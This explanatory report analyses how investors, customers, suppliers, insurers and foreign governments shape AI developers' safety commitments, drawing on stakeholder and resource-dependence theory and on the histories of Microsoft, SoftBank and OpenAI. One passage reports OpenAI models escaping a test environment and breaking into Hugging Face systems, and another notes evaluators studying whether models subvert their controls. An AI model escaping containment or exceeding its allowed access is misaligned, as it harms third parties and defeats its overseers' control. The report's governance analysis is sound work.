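# How investors, customers, foreign governments and other outside parties influence AI developers' safety commitments

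## What does it mean to have leverage over an AI developer without a mandate?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish promises about how they will test those models, which uses they will forbid and when they will hold a model back. Many of these promises go beyond what the law requires, so whether a company makes, keeps or drops them depends partly on people with no official role in enforcing them. A regulator who finds that a developer has broken a safety law may fine it, using authority that a legislature created for the purpose. A large customer who objects to the same conduct acts for its own reasons and can only stop buying, though losing that customer may well cost the developer more than the fine.

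### Safety commitments

A safety commitment is a developer's stated promise about how it will test, limit, delay or withhold its AI systems, whether or not the law requires it. The most elaborate are frontier safety frameworks, published policies that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its version, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI can also change that threshold itself, and it said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

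A usage restriction is a term in a contract or policy that forbids certain uses of a model. Anthropic bars customers from using its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In 2026, the US Department of Defense pressed it to drop those limits.

Developers also promise to let outsiders examine their models and safety work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

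Pledges to slow down are the newest and vaguest kind of safety commitment. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that developers need to pace their work. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly endorsed it within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, noted that nobody yet knew whether the four agreed on what "slow" means. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from Anthropic's later filing for a stock market listing that the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

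A commitment is more useful to people outside the company if they can easily tell whether the company has kept it. Whether METR's staff have desks and logins at Anthropic is a yes-or-no question, but an investor who wanted to hold Altman to his endorsement of a slower pace would first have to work out what he had promised.

### Leverage and the parties who have it

Leverage over a developer is the ability to harm it, or withhold a benefit from it, enough to affect its decisions. Most people don't have this ability. Someone who cancels a monthly chatbot subscription reduces the developer's revenue, but by too little to change what it does.

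Suppliers of computing power are at the other end of the scale. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That comes to about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, more than Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the first half of 2026 (about $2.7 billion). Revenue has grown quickly since, to $16.8 billion in the third quarter by Mowshowitz's figure, but a company that buys this much computing power can't easily replace a supplier. How much leverage this gives the supplier depends on the contract, because a supplier that has promised capacity for years may not be free to withdraw it over a disagreement about safety.

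The two basic ways of pressing an organisation are usually called exit and voice, terms that come from the economist Albert Hirschman. Exit means leaving, whether by selling shares, cancelling a contract or refusing to supply, while voice means staying and making demands. The two work together, since a developer has more reason to listen to a customer who could plausibly leave.

An outside party is an actor, other than the developer's management, staff and regulators, that has leverage but no mandate over safety. The main ones are:

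- investors, who supply money, whether in private funding rounds or on the stock market
- businesses and consumers, who supply revenue
- chip makers, cloud companies and app stores, who supply computing power or a route to users
- insurers, who take on part of the developer's financial risk
- foreign governments, who control access to their markets

Outside parties can use their leverage to weaken a safety commitment as well as to strengthen one. An investor who fears a late product can threaten to leave just as credibly as one who fears a catastrophe. Some outside parties also have mixed motives. Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for computing infrastructure, and it warns investors that major cloud providers also compete with it through their own models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

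### The four parts of a mandate

A mandate is authority to oversee a developer's safety, granted by law or by an agreement the developer has accepted. It defines which matters its holder may oversee, what steps the holder must follow and to whom the holder answers.

A mandate over one part of a developer's business may not extend to safety. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has authority over Anthropic's planned share sale under the Securities Act of 1933, and it answers to Congress and the courts. Nobody may sell the shares until their registration takes effect, according to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But the Commission's authority is limited to what a company tells investors. It can hold up the sale over a badly described risk, but it has no mandate over safety and no say in whether Anthropic releases a dangerous model.

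Suppose a customer threatens to cancel unless a developer changes its testing. The customer's authority to make this demand comes, in a sense, from its freedom to spend its own money. But the demand can cover anything, the developer has no procedure for contesting it, and the customer answers to its own owners, who may care only about price.

Many cases fall between these two, and shareholders are the most familiar. Under the structure that Anthropic described in October 2026, each Class A share, the kind offered to the public, carries one vote. Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold, through a separate company, a single share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Ordinary shareholders also don't control most board seats, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, holds special shares that generally let it elect and remove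 a majority of the directors. The company's strategic business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them, so some of the firms with the most commercial leverage have less formal authority than a small Class A shareholder.

Even a shareholder with a decisive vote would have only a partial mandate. Company law and the company's charter authorize the shareholder to elect directors and set the scope and procedure for doing so, but nobody appointed the shareholder to protect the public. If a model harms people who neither bought it nor invested in it, shareholders do not have to answer for that loss, which is an externality (a harm or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it). Anthropic's directors must consider such people because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors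 must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The trust comes closer to having a mandate than any shareholder does, but Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, and on his reading the founders and employees together can overrule it.

A foreign government's full mandate ends at its borders. The European Union may set conditions for models sold in its member states, but it has no comparable authority over a product that an American company keeps off the European market, or over that company's general policy on when to pause. If the company changes its policy worldwide to avoid running two versions, the Union has obtained through leverage a change it had no mandate to require.

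Home governments can have gaps in their mandates too. The US federal government reviews new models, but developers have no legal duty to take part. When Axios described the process in August 2026, nobody had released its details, so the public could not tell what the review covered.

### Power, legitimacy and urgency

A mandate is only one reason managers listen to someone. In *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (1997), which became a standard work in management studies, Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood argue that managers pay more attention to a stakeholder the more of three attributes they perceive in it: power, legitimacy and urgency. Power is the ability to make the firm do what it otherwise would not, through force, money or reputation. Legitimacy is the general perception that a claim is proper. Urgency is the degree to which a claim is both time-sensitive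 and critical to the person making it.

A stakeholder with only power is called "dormant", one with only legitimacy "discretionary", and one with only urgency "demanding". A stakeholder with two of these attributes is "dominant" (power and legitimacy), "dangerous" (power and urgency) or "dependent" (legitimacy and urgency). A stakeholder with all three is "definitive", and managers will deal with its claim first.

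Placing the outside parties of an AI developer takes some judgement, because the attributes shift with events and because a party may have a legitimate claim about price or supply and a much weaker one about safety. For a demand about safety, a plausible sorting is this:

| Party | Power | Legitimacy | What makes it urgent | Usual class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large private investor | High while the developer needs money | Moderate, through the investment contract | A funding round | Dominant, then definitive |
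| Small shareholder after a listing | Low | Moderate, through the vote | A shareholder meeting | Discretionary |
| Large business customer | High if hard to replace | Moderate, through the contract | Renewal, or a failure that hurts the customer | Dominant, then definitive |
| Individual consumer | Low unless many act together | Moderate, as a user | A public scandal | Discretionary, then dependent |
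| Chip or cloud supplier | Very high | Low, since its contract concerns supply | A shortage or a dispute | Dormant, then dangerous |
| Insurer | High only if the developer needs cover | Moderate, since safety affects claims | Renewal after a large loss | Dominant or discretionary |
| Foreign government | High in a large market | High at home, disputed beyond | A new law or an incident | Dominant at home, dangerous beyond |

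The scheme labels an outside party "dangerous" if it has power and an urgent demand but lacks accepted legitimacy, whether or not the demand is a good one. A chip maker that refused to supply a reckless developer would count as dangerous in this sense, though its refusal might benefit the world.

The table omits members of the public who would suffer if a model went badly wrong, because they have no leverage. In the scheme they are dependent stakeholders, whose claim is urgent and legitimate but who have no power, so they get what they need only if somebody stronger takes up their cause. This dependence is the main reason to care what investors and customers want. It is also a reason for caution, because the scheme predicts only whom managers will notice, and whom they ought to notice is a separate question. Political theorists address that question by distinguishing input legitimacy, which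 comes from who had a say in a decision, from output legitimacy, which comes from how good its results are.

Urgency is the least helpful of the three for deciding who counts, because it mostly affects when managers respond. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face already had a legitimate interest in OpenAI's testing practices, but the attack made that interest hard to ignore. By October Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face about a role as an outside evaluator.

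### Boundary cases

Employees are insiders, but they can press a developer in the same two ways as outsiders. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued to Axios that OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it had not paused some of its work in August. His claim is speculative, though several people who had led safety work at OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, had just left. Unlike customers, employees are also subject to leverage from the developer. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC article. OpenAI disputes this.

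Invited evaluators have something close to a mandate, because the developer has agreed to their role. METR's arrangement with Anthropic has a source, a scope and a procedure. CNA reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but may require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers have less freedom, because they need the company's approval to publish.

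At OpenAI the scope is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and who may explain publicly what limits they worked under. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects the relationships to deepen. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that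 the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September.

All of these evaluators are borderline cases because the developer picks them and none of the published terms lets them stop a release. They have a mandate to evaluate and, within limits, to publish what they find. Any further effect depends on who reads their reports and what those readers can withhold from the developer.

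State attorneys general have all four parts of a mandate, but its scope is general law rather than AI safety specifically. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and later subpoenaed OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). His legal grounds are public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

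Bonta must therefore fit a complaint about AI testing into laws written for businesses in general. The suit seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). That is a small sum for a developer of this size unless the court counts a very large number of violations. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also have unusual and more specific powers to regulate nonprofits such as OpenAI (Clark, 2025). The two offices used these powers to set terms for the company's restructuring in 2025.

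A home government that buys AI is the hardest case to classify. The US government could legislate on safety, but a department that negotiates a contract is a customer, and it may want fewer restrictions where a regulator would want more. Unlike a private customer, which can only withdraw its own business, it can also use the state's legal powers. In its contract dispute with Anthropic over usage limits, the Pentagon used the supply-chain risk designation, a procurement measure that excludes a supplier from defence work as a security threat.

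## How does outside pressure change a safety commitment?

Most outside pressure on a safety commitment follows the same steps, and it can fail at any of them. The developer depends on an outside party for something. The Pentagon, for example, could pressure Anthropic because Anthropic had business to lose. The outside party makes a demand and backs it with a threat or an offer that the developer believes. The party also needs some way to observe whether the developer complies. The developer then agrees, refuses or does something in between.

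### Dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson treated power as a property of a relationship, not of a person or group. In his definition, A depends on B more when A cares more about goals that B can help or hinder, and less when A can more easily reach those goals elsewhere. B's power over A is the amount of resistance from A that B could overcome, and Emerson set it equal to A's dependence on B. So a cloud company has power over a developer to the extent that the developer needs computing capacity and can't get it from anyone else.

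Two companies can depend on each other. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) discusses the example of General Motors and Fisher Body. General Motors could not readily buy car bodies in volume elsewhere, and Fisher relied on General Motors as its main buyer. A bank that has built its customer service around one developer's model is in a similar position. If the bank left, the developer would lose revenue, but the bank would suffer too.

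Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied this idea to whole organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the main statement of resource dependence theory. As Gustiawan (2021) summarises it in *The Control System and External Control of Organization*, an organisation's dependence on another is determined by how important the resource is, how much discretion the other party has over its allocation and use, and how few substitutes there are. A resource may account for a tiny share of spending and still be critical if the organisation can't function without it, as Nienhüser (2008) explains in *Resource Dependence Theory*. For example, an AI developer might spend little on payment processing, but it could not sell subscriptions if every processor refused to deal with it.

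Nienhüser considers the theory well confirmed. Davis and Cobb are more guarded, because the early evidence on mergers and shared directors came from comparing whole industries, and a pattern across industries may not hold for individual firms. For instance, Pfeffer and Salancik reported a pattern in how often competitors shared directors, although US law had banned the practice since 1914. Their industry categories were probably so broad that they counted makers of paint and perfume as competitors.

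An organisation can also make itself less dependent. According to Emerson, the weaker side of a relationship can care less about what the stronger side provides, find other sources of it, become more valuable to the stronger side, or form a coalition. A developer might sign up a second cloud provider, or agree with its rivals on common usage restrictions so that a buyer can't play them off against each other.

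Growth also helps a developer resist outside pressure. Pfeffer and Salancik, quoted in a textbook by Scott and Davis, observe that large organisations can better resist immediate pressure and have more time to adapt to threats. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twice its quarterly average in the first half of the year, so a customer whose spending stayed the same made up about half as large a share of revenue as before.

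### Demands, threats and replies

A threat is credible if the party making it could carry it out without much harm to itself. A customer that has already tested an alternative can credibly threaten to leave, but one that would need a year to switch may be bluffing.

The outside party also has to be able to tell whether its demand was met. Nienhüser writes that organisations can escape a demand by creating the illusion that they have already met it, or by controlling the relevant information and helping to define the criteria for compliance. AI developers are well placed to do this because they write their own frontier safety frameworks and run many of the tests themselves. A buyer can limit this by demanding something it can check, such as a report from a named outside evaluator before each release.

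A developer under outside pressure has many options between full agreement and open refusal. ESSEC Knowledge's *Dealing With Conflicting Institutional Demands*, a business school article on organisations that face incompatible expectations, describes compromise, avoidance, defiance and manipulation. A developer might compromise by allowing one customer a forbidden use under close monitoring. It might avoid the conflict by quietly ceasing to enforce a restriction that remains in its published policy. Manipulation means influencing the source of the pressure, for example by offering a critical investor a seat on an advisory board. Someone who reads only the published policy could easily miss all of these responses.

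### Exit and voice

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes between customers leaving (exit) and complaining (voice). If a company moves its work from one AI model to another, the developer may not know whether the reason was safety, price or speed. The developer can learn more from voice, which *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, an essay on Hirschman's work, calls "rich in information". But Hirschman considered exit generally costless unless the customer feels some loyalty, while complaining takes time, effort and perhaps money.

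In an article about Hirschman, Lowenstein (2025) points out that customers who leave a firm can no longer use voice, meaning complaints to the firm, so the threat of leaving helps them only until they leave. A customer who cares about safety may therefore have the most influence shortly before a contract comes up for renewal. Hirschman also observed in *Exit, Voice, Loyalty* (extract reprinted in 1994) that the exit of a firm's most quality-conscious customers fatally weakens voice. If the customers who worry most about an AI developer's testing are the first to cancel, the developer hears fewer complaints from those who remain.

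Exit is nonetheless popular. In 2020, 38% of Americans were boycotting at least one company (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, *Exit vs. Voice*, 2020). *Exit versus Voice* (2022), by the same economists, compares the two strategies in a formal model where companies cause externalities and some people care about them. In this model, if a majority of investors are even slightly socially responsible, voice produces the best outcome for society, while exit does so only if everybody is significantly responsible. If most investors are purely selfish, exit works better than voice, though neither generally produces the best outcome.

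This result strongly supports voice, but it assumes that a responsible majority of investors can get its way. Anthropic's co-founders are to hold just over half of the votes on general matters, so they could outvote the other shareholders even if a majority of those shareholders agreed on a demand.

### When a developer gives way

Resource dependence theory explains why organisations listen to some parties more than others, but, as Nienhüser also notes, it is less clear about when organisations will comply and when they will resist. As a simple rule, a developer gives way if it would lose less than p × L by granting the demand. Here L is what the developer loses if the party carries out its threat, and p is the chance, as the developer sees it, that the party will do so. For an offer, L is the benefit the developer forgoes by refusing, and p is the chance that the party would deliver it.

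L is large if the developer depends on the party, but p is small if the party depends on the developer too much to leave. For pressure to work, a buyer must also be able to tell real compliance from an announcement. Otherwise, an announcement is enough to keep the buyer, and the developer has no reason to spend money on complying.

Suppose a buyer who brings in $200 million a year demands extra testing that would cost the developer $100 million. If the buyer left, the developer would expect to replace 75% of the lost revenue with other customers, so its loss, L, would be $50 million. It puts the probability that the buyer leaves, p, at 0.5. The expected loss, p × L, is $25 million, which is less than the cost of the testing, so the developer refuses. It would refuse even if it were certain that the buyer would leave, because $50 million is still less than $100 million.

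Suppose the threat spreads to other customers, who bring in $3 billion a year. If the developer could again replace 75% of the revenue, it stands to lose $750 million. At a probability of 0.2, this adds $150 million to the expected loss, for a total of $175 million, and the developer yields. It would yield at any probability above 0.1. The first buyer spends too little to change the decision alone, so its best strategy is to persuade others to make the same demand. If a developer earned most of its revenue from a few buyers, the threat of losing one could be enough to make it yield.

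The rule leaves several things out:

- **Principle.** Some managers may refuse a demand at any price because they think it is wrong. One could call this an infinite cost of granting the demand, but that merely restates the refusal.
- **Staff reactions.** If researchers would resign over a weaker commitment, their departure adds to the cost of weakening it. Freedman's claim that OpenAI's pause in August saved it from losing more researchers, if true, is a case of staff making it costlier to carry on.
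- **Reputation for yielding.** Other parties treat past success as a sign that pressure works, so "meek" organisations attract further demands, as Nienhüser reports. Suppose the developer in the example sees an 80% chance that yielding will bring one more demand of the same size, which it would also have to grant. The expected cost rises to $180 million, and refusing becomes slightly cheaper again.
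- **Opposite pressures.** An investor may threaten to leave if a release is late while a customer threatens to leave if it is rushed. The developer then has to compare two expected losses, and the party with the better argument may well have the smaller threat.

Granting a demand can also get easier over time. Emerson described "cost reduction", in which someone under pressure changes their values so that giving in hurts less. A developer that drops a usage restriction to keep a customer may later decide that the restriction was never necessary. Less pressure would then be enough to make it drop the next one.

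### Channels

Investors can pressure a developer by attaching conditions to their money. Customers can write requirements into contracts, which may give them a legal remedy as well as the option of leaving. Suppliers and governments can deny access to computing power, an app store or a national market. Outside parties can also ask for disclosure, which may matter most to the third parties who read it. When an insurer raises a premium or investors sell shares without making an explicit demand, managers have to guess what would reverse the change.

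An outside party with enough power may also influence who runs the developer. According to Nienhüser, Pfeffer and Salancik thought that outsiders control organisations mainly in this way, because those who control critical resources favour executives who will protect their interests. A new chief executive could then weaken or strengthen a safety commitment even if no outsider had mentioned it.

Compliance in advance is the hardest channel to study. A developer may abandon a restriction before publishing it because it expects a large customer to object, or add a test because it expects an insurer to ask for one. Emerson's definition of power includes power that nobody has yet used, but he noted that power becomes observable only when someone makes an unwelcome demand. Records of public disputes therefore omit some outside influence, and researchers can't tell from them whether the missing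 part mostly strengthens or weakens commitments.

One published list contains fifteen ways to influence AI companies. Six are economic: investing in the companies, selling to them, buying from them, shaping their market, changing their supply of talent and insuring them. The other nine include working for the companies, regulating them, suing them and changing what society expects of them. The list is useful because it is broad, but its author spent only a day thinking about it and did not analyse how effective each method is. The author also notes that investing has the drawback of helping the company build dangerous systems sooner.

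### The case for governing AI through markets

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) makes the most developed argument for using economic pressure. It proposes insurance, auditing, procurement standards and investor due diligence to complement regulation. Each gives someone a financial reason to find out how risky a developer is and to charge it for the risk. The paper does not claim that markets alone can protect society.

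Their formula for the value of an AI investment is RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X), where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of the return (how widely it might vary) and λ is the investor's aversion to risk. Suppose a safety testing programme lowers the expected return by $500 million and the standard deviation by $2 billion. An investor with a λ of 0.5 values the reduction in risk at $1 billion and wants the programme. An investor with a λ of 0.1 values the reduction at only $200 million and would rather skip the programme.

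Tomei and colleagues say that λ, which measures how much investors reward caution, is low during AI hype cycles. If so, investors reward caution least when developers have the most money to build with. The formula also leaves out harm to people outside the deal unless someone deliberately includes it.

The proposal is based on standardised disclosure. Developers would report, for example, how much computing power they spend on safety work each quarter and what their adversarial tests found. Without common measures, an investor or insurer can't compare two developers, and may become too cautious or too confident. The standards are also meant to prevent "safety washing", the AI equivalent of the superficial compliance that inconsistent measures encouraged in environmental and social investment funds.

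The evidence comes from other industries. When insurers raised premiums for commercial buildings in areas prone to natural disasters, owners installed new roofs and made other improvements. Zoom hired outside security firms after critics found weaknesses in its video-calling service. BP lost 55% of its market value after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, and investors then pressed it to disclose more about its risks. These cases show that financial pressure can change a company's conduct. But a building's owner suffers directly if the roof fails, while a reckless AI developer may harm mostly other people. At BP and Zoom, the pressure also came only after the problem was public, which would be too late if the first serious AI accident were a catastrophe.

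Buyers can apply pressure earlier through procurement, because they set conditions before they pay. The US military has an annual budget of $916 billion, and foreign suppliers that want its business must also meet its standards. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of compliance can keep smaller firms out.

### Displacement to rivals

Tomei and colleagues expect a virtuous circle, in which safer developers attract capital and contracts and their competitors copy them. This requires customers and investors to value safety enough to pay for it. If they mainly want speed or fewer refusals, pressure that makes one developer more careful may just send its business to a less careful rival.

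In another invented example, a careful developer handles 100 units of work and causes one incident per unit, while its rival causes two per unit. Under pressure, the careful developer adopts a stricter commitment that cuts its rate to 0.8. If no customers leave, the same work produces 80 incidents instead of 100. But each unit that moves to the rival adds 1.2 incidents, so the stricter commitment increases total incidents if more than about 17 units move.

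Exit by safety-minded customers and investors has a related weakness, which is that others can take their place. An investor who sells needs a buyer, who may care less about safety, and a customer who leaves frees up computing capacity that the developer can sell to someone else. In a competitive world, exit does less than voice to make firms behave responsibly, according to the working paper by Broccardo and colleagues.

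Displacement is smaller if buyers make the same demand of every developer, or if the pressure comes from a supplier that every developer needs. It is larger if only one developer is open to pressure, perhaps because it has made the most promises. The prospect of displacement also makes demands for weaker commitments harder to resist, because managers who want to keep a contract can argue that a rival would accept the same terms.

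## What can private investors demand in return for money?

Building frontier models costs more than most developers earn, so they keep going back to investors, who can make new demands each time. Microsoft invested in OpenAI four times between 2019 and 2024. Few publicly known investor demands mention safety. Most concern profit, ownership or who runs the company, and they affect safety commitments indirectly, by changing who has the power to keep them.

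### The tools of private capital

An investor who pays in stages keeps some leverage after the first payment. In 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to add a second billion, according to court filings reviewed by GeekWire. An option like this lets the investor see how the company behaves before paying more. Even without one, an investor can decline to join the next funding round without breaking a contract or needing a vote.

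Investors can also make their money conditional on an event. Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, writes that OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would have turned the money into debt unless the company adopted a more conventional for-profit structure. Unlike most shareholders, lenders can demand repayment, so this condition made it expensive for OpenAI to keep its existing structure. More often, conversion rights let an investor exchange a loan or some other interest for shares once the company has become valuable.

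An approval right lets an investor block certain decisions, such as a merger or a change of legal structure. A board seat comes with a vote on everything the board decides. A board observer can't vote but attends meetings, which gives the investor early warning of decisions it may want to resist.

### Microsoft's first billion

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its 2018 charter it made an unusually demanding safety commitment, promising to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The software developer Simon Willison notes that the charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

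In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, and Microsoft invested its first $1 billion. In exchange, Microsoft became the exclusive cloud supplier and received an exclusive one-year licence to commercialise one model, which OpenAI could not release as open source that year. These terms appear in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

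Microsoft also obtained approval rights. An OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the exhibits, lists "Major Decisions", including any merger, that needed the consent of investors holding a majority of the contributed capital. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block a merger on its own.

Dario Amodei then led safety work at OpenAI, and his top safety demand in the negotiations was the promise to assist a rival. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft could veto the kind of merger the promise might require. This account comes from Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation based partly on Amodei's private notes.

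The memo confirms that Microsoft had the veto, but we know of Amodei's demand and surprise only from a magazine's account of one participant's notes. Neither source shows that Microsoft meant to keep OpenAI from fulfilling the promise. Large investors routinely ask for a say over mergers, because a bad one could wipe out their stake. OpenAI could still have stopped competing without Microsoft's consent, but it would probably have needed that consent to hand its staff and technology to a rival.

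The court order also gives the limits on what Microsoft could take out:

| Date | Investment | Limit on Microsoft's return | Limit as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | 6 at first |

The caps add up to $92 billion, the return that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected in a January 2023 memo to its board, according to GeekWire's report of the trial. Any profit beyond the caps was meant for the nonprofit. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, doubted in 2019 that the cap was "terribly constraining", because it was larger than 90% of public companies.

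By 2022 Microsoft was apparently using the next instalment of its investment in OpenAI to press for revenue. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, testified that Altman told her the company had to reach a revenue target of $100 million to keep Microsoft's investment coming. OpenAI expanded its sales team. Murati's account of Microsoft's demand is secondhand, and Altman may have cited pressure from Microsoft because he wanted faster sales himself. He was also a willing partner, having written to Microsoft in 2021 that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

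### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board did not consult Microsoft, which had no seat on it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard the news 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did.

Microsoft responded by offering jobs to OpenAI's staff. By the next evening it had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, and on the Sunday Nadella announced that he was ready to hire Altman and key colleagues. Microsoft estimated that it would cost about $25 billion to absorb the team and match the employees' pay and unvested shares. The following day Nadella signalled that Microsoft would play a bigger part in OpenAI's governance (Jones, 2023, *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*).

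About 90% of OpenAI's staff backed Altman's threat to rebuild the company at Microsoft, according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, a journalist's analysis of a letter that OpenAI's lawyers sent in May 2025. In the letter, the lawyers deny that employees acted only for money. A former employee who had signed in support of Altman called that denial "a blatant lie", because staff were about to sell shares and some had millions of dollars at stake.

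Investor pressure and staff pressure are hard to separate here. Microsoft's job offer made the employees' threat to leave believable, and it was powerful because they wanted to leave. In terms of the p × L rule, the board stood to lose nearly the whole company (L), and after the offer it had to treat that loss as likely (p). Microsoft could also have threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing power, but the texts GeekWire describes contain the job offer and no such threat.

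While he negotiated his return, Altman texted with Microsoft's executives about possible directors, whose names GeekWire later published. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. Neither joined the board. Nadella also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom OpenAI appointed later. Larry Summers became a director even though Smith had called him "too risky". Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored him. The texts are a partial record, since Musk's lawyers chose the exhibits.

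Altman returned to OpenAI on 21 November. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo remained on the new three-person board. Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone* reports that during the crisis the old board had also approached Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, about merging the two companies. The idea did not get far, and if it had, the board would probably have run into Microsoft's veto.

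Microsoft then pushed for an observer seat and got one without a vote, GeekWire reported. It gave up the seat in July 2024, citing "significant progress" at OpenAI, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). According to a court order published by Law360 (2025), antitrust regulators had begun to investigate the arrangement. If the investigation was the real reason Microsoft gave up the seat, competition regulators undid part of what it had won through its leverage as an investor.

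No written safety commitment is known to have changed that week, but the episode made it much harder for a later board to believe it could use its power to remove a chief executive for the sake of the mission. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why he had suggested nobody with a background in safety, Nadella answered that he didn't think safety was the problem.

### The SoftBank deadline

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would abandon its capped-profit structure, under a plan that would also have ended the nonprofit's control. Three months later it completed a $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reported that OpenAI had to restructure by the end of 2025 to receive the full amount. Accounts differ on how much was at risk. The journalist's analysis of the lawyers' letter puts it at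 $10 billion of SoftBank's $30 billion share, while GeekWire, citing court filings, describes the whole financing as dependent on the restructuring.

OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that "many potential investors" had declined to invest because of its governance. A journalist sees a contradiction with earlier reports that one of the company's funding rounds was oversubscribed, but both could be true, since a round can attract more money than it needs even if many investors decline.

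The court order reproduced by FindLaw records that in February 2022, long before SoftBank's deadline, Altman had shared plans with Microsoft to restructure OpenAI, partly to remove the nonprofit from formal control. SoftBank therefore did not simply force the change. Managers can easily accept a condition they already favour, and it gives them an argument against anyone who objects, because a refusal now means losing billions of dollars.

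The deadline strengthened Microsoft's position too. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" in OpenAI, but he confirmed that its approval rights from 2019 covered the restructuring. If Microsoft had refused, OpenAI could not have met SoftBank's condition. OpenAI's adviser, Goldman Sachs, valued OpenAI at $353 billion, while Microsoft's adviser, Morgan Stanley, valued it at between $122 billion and $177 billion. In September 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI provisionally set Microsoft's stake at 32.5%.

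Former employees and dozens of nonprofits objected to the original plan, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could block it. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI said that the nonprofit would keep control. SoftBank's finance chief told investors that, for SoftBank, "nothing has really changed". SoftBank may have been willing to go ahead because it cared mainly about owning ordinary shares without a cap on profits, or because it expected the nonprofit's control to be weak.

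### Ownership and control after October 2025

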